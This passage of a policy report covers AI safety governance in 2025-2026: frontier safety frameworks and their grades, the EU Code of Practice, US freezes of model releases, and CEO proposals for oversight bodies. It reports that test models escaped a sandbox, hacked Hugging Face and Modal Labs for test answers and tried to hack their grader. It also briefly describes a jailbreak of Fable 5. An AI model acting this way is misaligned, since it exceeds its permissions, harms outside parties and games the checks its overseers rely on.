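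That promise was far stronger than any the companies had made to the White House, and it made no exception for a company whose rivals were pressing ahead. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran or commissioned its own tests and judged the results. It could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or if their commercial sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society. It had to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing its risks "if at all", so a company could comply without involving any, as long as it said so.

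The signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", as long as they published the changes and their reasons. This was sensible when the science was so new, but it meant that a company could later weaken its framework and still follow the agreed procedure.

### How the signatories look in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies. The table shows some of the grades from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) beside the original list of Seoul signatories. Z.ai is the newer name of Zhipu.ai.

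| Company | Original Seoul signatory | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Seven of the nine companies had made the same promise in Seoul, but their frameworks received grades from B− to F, and nobody had the power to act on the failures. Z.ai had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline. The reviewers told Mistral to publish a full framework. xAI's framework did not link crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which was the main point of the Seoul commitments.

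The overall grades call for some caution because each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. But whether a company has published a framework is a matter of fact, and companies have a poor record of publishing them.

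### The retreat from pausing alone

The companies with the best frameworks have gone back on a different part of them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

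In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

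Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, separating what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities had given less clear results than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act. Google DeepMind makes the related point in its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them.

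These reasons are self-serving but not foolish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a company that promises to pause alone is agreeing to accept the worst payoff. It may make that promise while the danger threshold is far away and find it much harder to keep when the threshold is close. There is even a case for replacing a promise nobody expects a company to keep with a weaker one that it might.

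The weaker promise can easily stop restraining anyone. Suppose four developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival releases a similar one without comparable safeguards. If a fifth developer, which promised nothing, releases such a model, the other four may release theirs without breaking their promises. Each also decides for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, when it would benefit from deciding that they are not. The tests by FAR.AI in July 2026 found real differences even among the leading American companies, so a developer that wanted an excuse might easily find one.

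The same condition appears in the companies' more recent calls for restraint. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute's July description of these offers, a pause would begin only if several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

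An offer to stop if everyone else stops is a reasonable move in a Stag Hunt, but it requires no sacrifice while its conditions are so far from being met. The four companies' retreat is more informative because they gave up a promise that had begun to look burdensome, which suggests that public commitment and reputation were not enough to hold them to it.

### Europe's code and the law behind it

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it covers duties that are already law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms serious enough to spread across society. The Act states these duties broadly, which can leave developers unsure how much testing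 is enough, so independent experts drafted the Code to clarify what is expected.

A developer that signs and follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means. The European Commission, which enforces the rules through its AI Office, warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information. A company therefore can't free-ride by staying out of the Code, as it can by staying out of a pledge.

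The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to the most capable models and, like the Seoul commitments, calls for a written framework, risk thresholds and testing before release. Companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework and then judged their own performance. Under the Code, they send the framework and a report on each covered model to the AI Office, and report serious incidents there. Officials with legal powers can then ask why a report omits something.

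More than two dozen companies signed the Code in the first weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It must show another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

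Meta signed both the White House and Seoul pledges without the kind of protest it made over the EU's Code of Practice, which it refused to sign in 2025. Its refusal suggests that it expected the Code to be a burden, which makes signing the Code better evidence of a company's intentions than signing the earlier pledges. The evidence is still imperfect, because the Code may simply be the easiest way to comply for a company that must obey the AI Act anyway. Mistral, for example, signed the Code but came last in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a year later.

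The law may also have influenced companies that disliked the Code. The institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, partly because its framework was more detailed. Two years of pledges had left much of this work undone, but the timing doesn't prove that the deadlines caused it. Reviewers still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

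The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $200 billion, the maximum is $6 billion, a large *F* in the terms used earlier. If the Commission caught one breach in ten and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine per breach would be $600 million, which a company might still accept to bring a leading model to market first. The power to withdraw a model could matter more, because withdrawal would stop the sales that the company broke the rules to win.

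### The developers ask to write more of the rules

A month after those powers took effect, leading developers were asking for a larger role in European safety policy. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported on 2 September that they wanted industry-led standards and more coordination on the pace of development. At the time, governments were examining several incidents in which AI models had hacked outside systems. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practice changes quickly enough to keep up with cybersecurity risks, and that developing it alongside government oversight could prevent a "race to the bottom".

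There is a good case for this, because a legislature cannot rewrite a law every time someone finds a new way to make a model attack a computer, and the people who know most about the problem often work for the developers. The Code already works in a similar way, providing detailed guidance that experts can revise under a law that changes slowly.

It matters whether the industry's rules would work under the AI Act or replace part of it. If developers write the test but the Commission can still fine a company that fails it, the penalty remains and the test may improve. If passing that test is enough to satisfy the Commission, developers will have gained control over how hard the law is to obey. Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke of working alongside government, which fits the first arrangement better but doesn't commit them to it.

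### Ten principles at Buckingham Palace

The newest shared text is less demanding than any of these. On 17 September 2026 King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, to consider whether they could agree on principles for developing AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, led confidential talks over the autumn and published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December.

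The principles describe AI as "an essential engine of human progress". The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists other principles, including that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The principles also call for developers to address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

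Reports differ on whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from those companies and Amazon only as participants who contributed to the text. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) says the five-page document has no list of signatories. Ditchley published the principles, so its account is the better guide, and the safest conclusion is that the companies helped write them and some welcomed the result. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, welcomed them in Ditchley's announcement.

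The difference matters because a company that has signed nothing can later say it only took part in a discussion. Most of the principles are so broad that even a signatory would find them hard to break, which is the problem Appia's specifications are meant to solve. Wang and colleagues had trouble deciding what counted as protecting children, and "honest and transparent by design" would be even harder to score.

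A few of the more detailed passages could be checked. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) cites a provision that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Faisal adds that a human must make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom. An inspector could visit a hospital and check whether a patient who was denied treatment can reach someone with the authority to reverse the decision. But the inspection would assess the hospital, because these provisions mostly concern the organisations that use AI. They put little pressure on a frontier developer deciding whether its next model is ready for release.

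Nobody checks whether companies follow the Ditchley principles. Ditchley said it wanted to describe values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis praised the principles for looking beyond regulation to questions about how people want to live with the technology. Judged by that aim, the lack of enforcement is not a failure, and a campaigner or member of parliament may still find it useful to quote the text at a company that helped write it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also sat on the index's review panel, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

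The King hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles, but they contain no timetable. LaCasse reported that in the same week the White House's AI task force set dates for four of the promises in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, its September accord with the developers. The first of those promises are due on 31 December.

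## Three rival chief executives propose an overseer

Under the pledges of 2023 and 2024, each developer decided when to release its models. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision. In less than four weeks it invited developers to show it their models early, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. By mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for a permanent overseer.

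### An invitation, a freeze and a request

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed the signing of a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the scheme, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would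 get it next.

The order did not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model. Only cyber abilities counted, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons would fall outside it. Because the tests were classified, a developer could ask about a particular model but could not look up the threshold and plan its next model around it.

Officials had until 1 August to finish this work, and they intervened twice before then. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers, but the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

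According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and judged that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, US and British officials and several outside groups had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours.

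That is only Anthropic's account, and the company had a commercial reason to play the finding down. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the directive. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether officials knew something worse. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government rules on technology.

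On 25 June, while the freeze was still in force, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it released the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved those companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. The difference matters a little because approval looks a lot like the licensing that Trump had disclaimed three weeks earlier.

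The model fell below OpenAI's "Cyber Critical" threshold because its most powerful version, tested on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, Fortune (2026) reported. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, and that OpenAI set the public release for 9 July.

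### Why a fixed rule began to look attractive

A company can plan around a 30-day review by waiting for the result before announcing a launch date, and if the rule applies to the whole industry, its rivals have to wait too. Anthropic could not plan for the freeze, which applied to models it had already deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its competitors kept selling models that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same things. A developer that cared only about revenue might therefore accept a delay to every model in return for protection from sudden orders.

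The freeze also weakened the case for voluntary testing, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch and lost the model anyway. A company has less reason to cooperate with a test if doing so does nothing to settle whether it may sell its model. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

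The freeze can't have prompted all three plans, though, because Amodei published his on 10 June, two days before it. Hassabis called the episode a wake-up call, but he had spent months privately building support for his plan before publishing it in July, according to Axios. The summer mostly changed the companies' alternative to regulation, which in May was being left alone and by July was another letter on a Friday afternoon.

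### Hassabis's plan, step by step

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. The AI industry would supply most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the body.

The body would start by choosing benchmarks, which are tests that score models, to decide which models to examine. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its nationality and whether or not it let others download the model. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, to vet key staff, to protect their systems from intruders and to spend enough on safety research.

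At first these companies would voluntarily share their models "up to" 30 days before release, as Hassabis put it. Kahn described this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum and no minimum, so a developer could take part by sharing its model the day before launch.

The body would then test what the model can do in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was involved. It could also test whether the model, when acting on its own, tries to get around safety restrictions or deceive people. Hassabis also wanted it to check for good practice, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and reasoning that people can read.

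Such tests go out of date quickly. Hassabis suggested revising them about every three months at first and replacing any that had become too easy to show differences between models. Developers would help design the early tests because they have much of the expertise. But a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them without making it safer, a form of what machine-learning researchers call overfitting. To prevent this, Hassabis proposed that the body build up its own technical staff and write secret tests independently of the developers.

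Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis wrote, the scheme could quickly become formal, and developers would have to pass the tests before deploying a frontier model in the US market. This step would turn a forum into something closer to a regulator, but it is also the vaguest. Hassabis gave no date for it and did not name who would judge whether the tests were good enough, and developers that dislike the results can always argue that the tests need more work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but told Kahn's readers that there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

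A private body cannot block access to the US market on its own, so the mandatory stage would need a public authority behind it. Kahn relayed a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That makes it a legally convenient choice, though its experience is with financial markets rather than biological weapons.

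Hassabis wanted the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He told Axios that most members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and that they would serve alongside people from industry and government. On paper, this board would be much more independent than that of the Frontier Model Forum, whose directors all work for its members. Most of the funding would still come from the companies being examined, and Hassabis wanted it to be substantial because the body would have to pay for computing power and compete with those companies for staff.

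The body's most ambitious power, which the proposal covers in half a sentence, is to coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. A tester that receives a finished model a few weeks before release would struggle to do this. It would need to know what companies were training, how much computing power they were using and whether they had really stopped, and the 30-day review provides none of that information. The review also misses any model that a company never releases but uses internally to build its successors.

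Hassabis and Amodei had different interests in a slowdown. Karpf's objection to Anthropic was that a leader gains when everyone slows down. Google had delayed its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model still did worse than the company wanted on some coding benchmarks, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cited. A company that is behind may welcome a slowdown that gives it time to catch up, so the two men's agreement on this point is weaker evidence of shared fear than it first appears.

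### Amodei's aviation agency

Amodei had already asked for stronger oversight in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared frontier models to aeroplanes, useful machines that can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He wanted regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

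Anthropic (2026) gave details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which it published with the essay. The rules would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and, at least every six months, publish a risk assessment that includes models they use only internally.

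Each company would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its risk report, and would publish a review that could disagree with the company's conclusions. Anthropic worried that companies would shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random, and that a common industry fund pay them. In the earlier game's terms, these measures raise *p*, the chance of detection, because a developer would have less influence over its evaluator.

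Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* summarized Amodei's proposal as a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. Anthropic's framework is firm about fines for companies that skip evaluations or fail to report incidents, but more tentative about blocking releases. It presents that power as a range of options and says governments could begin with a lighter version.

Those options include tight limits on the agency. It could act only on particular violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the danger. It might also have to win in court before acting, though in an emergency it could act first and seek approval afterwards. These limits would have prevented the government from freezing Fable with an unexplained letter. They would also have stopped officials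 from acting on a real danger if no outside evaluator had found it.

### Altman's international forum and OpenAI's domestic plan

In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set standards, analyse risks impartially and make AI available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent experts would sit on it. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which dates from 1957 and oversaw civilian nuclear energy even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes Altman as writing that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

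The forum's leverage would be access to the best American models, which a country that stayed out could lose. That would be a real penalty for a country with nothing comparable, but a much smaller one for China. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn reported almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that China had also called for a global AI organisation open to every country instead of one under American leadership.

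The companies had offered a version of this idea to the Group of Seven (G7) governments in June, when their executives joined heads of government at a summit in France. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the governments to accept, provided that they and civil society helped write the standards and that the standards were enforceable. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures, with the United States in the lead.

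OpenAI published a more specific plan for American law in early June, which Khan (2026) examined clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Developers would have to submit every frontier model to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, before release. But CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without waiting for the results. Khan concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It was uncertain whether CAISI would have them. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the job, and Kahn said the unit had lost influence in fights within the administration.

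The blueprint would also write the main requirements of three state AI safety laws into federal law and override the states on the same risks. Khan warned that Congress could cancel working state laws years before the federal tests were ready. Anthropic, by contrast, opposed any override unless the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposal. The two companies' plans therefore differ in what each would give up. OpenAI would get relief from state rules in return for accepting a test that cannot stop it from releasing a model.

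| Proposal | Scope | Funding | Legal force | Final authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Models above a benchmark threshold, from any country, open or closed | Mostly industry | Voluntary at first, then a condition of entering the US market | The body, under federal oversight |
| Amodei's FAA-style agency | Models above 10²⁵ training operations, from developers above a revenue or spending threshold | Public money or a common industry fund for evaluators | Mandatory by law | A government agency, with review by the courts |
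| Altman's international forum | Participating countries and companies | No plan reported | Access to AI in return for following the rules | Unsettled |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Frontier models, with no threshold yet | Developers hire auditors; the rest is unsettled | Mandatory testing without a power to block | The developer |

If a tester found, a week before launch, that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, OpenAI's blueprint would still allow the developer to release it, though the developer could face lawsuits if a catastrophe followed. The same is true in the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. In the mandatory stage, the developer would have to keep the model off the US market. Under the strongest version of Amodei's plan, an agency could order the developer to do so or ask a court for such an order. The forum's response would depend on rules that nobody has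 written.

### What the endorsers endorsed

Hassabis's plan drew praise that was unusual among such bitter competitors. Altman called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions", as Kahn reported. Musk runs the company behind the Grok models and had co-founded OpenAI partly because he worried about Google's power over AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the plan "important", according to The Information, and The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* quoted him describing the goal as "a frontier ecosystem that promotes innovation and choice".

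Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the most specific. He called the framework "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards that feed into policy. Even his statement covers only the early, advisory part of the plan. In these remarks, none of the four said that their company would hand over its next model, pay a share of the costs, accept a failing grade or slow down if the body asked. Musk endorsed a discussion, and even an opponent of regulation could share Nadella's goal of innovation and choice.

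The praise didn't commit anyone to act, but it may still have been useful. If the companies are in a Stag Hunt, public agreement from four rivals makes it easier for each to believe that the others might join. But neither Musk's company nor Microsoft was part of the September announcement of a joint standards body.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics attributed the agreement to self-interest. Kahn quoted the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry bent on racing ahead. A more precise version of the complaint is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing, auditing and paperwork cost a developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. The large company might gladly pay if the rule kept the small one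 out of its market.

The same rule could also be harder to satisfy for developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Hassabis wanted companies to work with the body on critical weaknesses that appear after release, and Anthropic's agency could in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. A company can update or turn off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies on other people's computers. A cautious tester would therefore want to be much surer about an open model before approving its release. This is partly unfair to open developers and partly reflects a real difference in risk.

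Hassabis's answer was to exempt models below the frontier, such as those from startups and universities, which would spare most small developers most of the time. But Khan described the similar requirements in OpenAI's blueprint as a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* objected that Hassabis's exemption likewise lasts only until the startup succeeds. The essay also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of pre-training, the main stage of building a model, roughly triples every year. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $12 million in four years. If the body did not change its threshold, far smaller companies would soon cross it.

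Hassabis said the body would keep updating the threshold. Tech Trenches replied that the incumbents would be paying for the body and would gladly let the threshold fall until it covered their smaller rivals. But the incumbents' incentives are mixed. OpenAI sells cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 alongside the most powerful one, and a low threshold would bring those under review too. A majority of independent directors might also resist a lower threshold. Outsiders could check Tech Trenches' prediction by watching how often the body raised the threshold and who argued against raising it.

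Raising the threshold creates a safety problem that neither side of this dispute has dealt with. If a model is worth testing this year because it can help someone make a biological weapon, a startup's model with the same ability will be just as dangerous in four years, when the frontier has moved far beyond it. Exempting that model protects competition but undermines the original purpose of testing. Hassabis warned Axios that open-source models could have today's hacking abilities, and worse, within 18 months, and his exemption might cover some of those models by then.

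Anthropic's thresholds make the opposite trade-off. The test of revenue or spending addresses much of the complaint about cost, because a covered company can probably afford to comply. At $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical $20 million bill would be 4%. However, a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt, and as training became more efficient, dangerous models would increasingly fall below 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic acknowledged the second weakness and suggested that a threshold based on abilities might eventually make sense, but that would bring back the problem of startups that can't afford to comply.

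The seats for open-source representatives address a different part of the complaint. These representatives could object to a test that an open developer has no way of passing, or to a threshold that suits the companies funding the body. But they would need allies to win a vote, and Hassabis did not specify how many seats there would be or who would fill them. A large company that publishes some of its models could claim to represent open source as plausibly as a volunteer project could. Having a seat also would not cover the cost of a developer's tests. Charging developers according to their revenue would help a newcomer more, but Hassabis did not say how the industry would divide the cost.

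## The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A week after Hassabis published his plan for a federally overseen standards body, OpenAI disclosed a breach that made the idea look urgent. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken out of a supposedly sealed test environment, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's production systems. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. They also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios.

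Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. A rule requiring developers to report incidents promptly would have done little good in those first days, because the developer did not know it had one to report. Pre-release testing would also have missed the more capable model, which OpenAI said was an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

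Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) later described a narrower pause that covered parts of OpenAI's frontier development. By then, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

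### A petition addressed to Washington

Employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" petition on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* named Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the first signatories. Pachocki signed too, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so almost a quarter of the first signatories signed anonymously.

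The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, in case the world needed them. It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted only the option of a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

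The endorsement required very little of the companies, since the US government had to act next. It may still have helped the later talks, because an executive wondering whether a rival would ever agree to common limits could now see that the rival's chief scientist had signed a public request for the means to enforce them.

### Amodei's second step

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei went further and said that companies had to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building its own successors, which was speeding up progress sharply. The second was the behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face breach. He compared these agents to a "fanatically devoted collective". They had attacked targets that nobody had assigned, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program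 that graded them.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models are much more useful to study, and he argued that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside checkers with employee-like access. Anthropic promised to accept them without waiting for other companies. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

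A joint standards body belongs to the second step. Amodei warned that some of the most useful coordination at that stage would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within a week, a group of chatbot subscribers had sued the companies over their leaders' support for a slowdown.

OpenAI confirmed the joint work with Anthropic and Google on 15 September. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the work had been under way for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The work therefore probably began after the breach and before Amodei's essay.

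### The order that stalled

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, much as Hassabis had proposed. Most of what is publicly known about how that plan failed comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, a 24 September report that relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter". 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* set out that report's findings in detail for Chinese readers.

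According to these unnamed people, the White House considered a regulatory body run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed new regulation. Stan, summarising the same report, wrote that the draft did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both accounts may be right, since the two executives' opposition could have strengthened officials who already disliked the idea.

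Huang's opposition is documented. At a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, he called the warnings about AI "irresponsible" and said that the prospect of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science". The Straits Times reported that President Trump, who telephoned Huang while he was on stage, had dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes". If that was the president's view, the draft order was unlikely to go ahead, whatever Zuckerberg and Huang said.

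Nvidia's and Meta's motives deserve the same suspicion as those of the companies that wanted the order. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so it could lose sales if development slowed. Meta competes with all three planners and would have had to follow rules it had no part in proposing.

The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further, 李 wrote. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, and the administration was not pushing for new rules of its own.

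This account makes SAFA look less like an attempt to escape regulation, because it describes the companies turning to SAFA after they asked for federal oversight and failed to get it. But the account is favorable to the companies, and its unnamed sources may include people who work for them. It also leaves unclear how strong the federal body in the draft order would have been.

### What SAFA would do

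According to unnamed sources, SAFA's four main jobs would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) stressed that the founders wanted a working system of tests and audits instead of general ethical principles.

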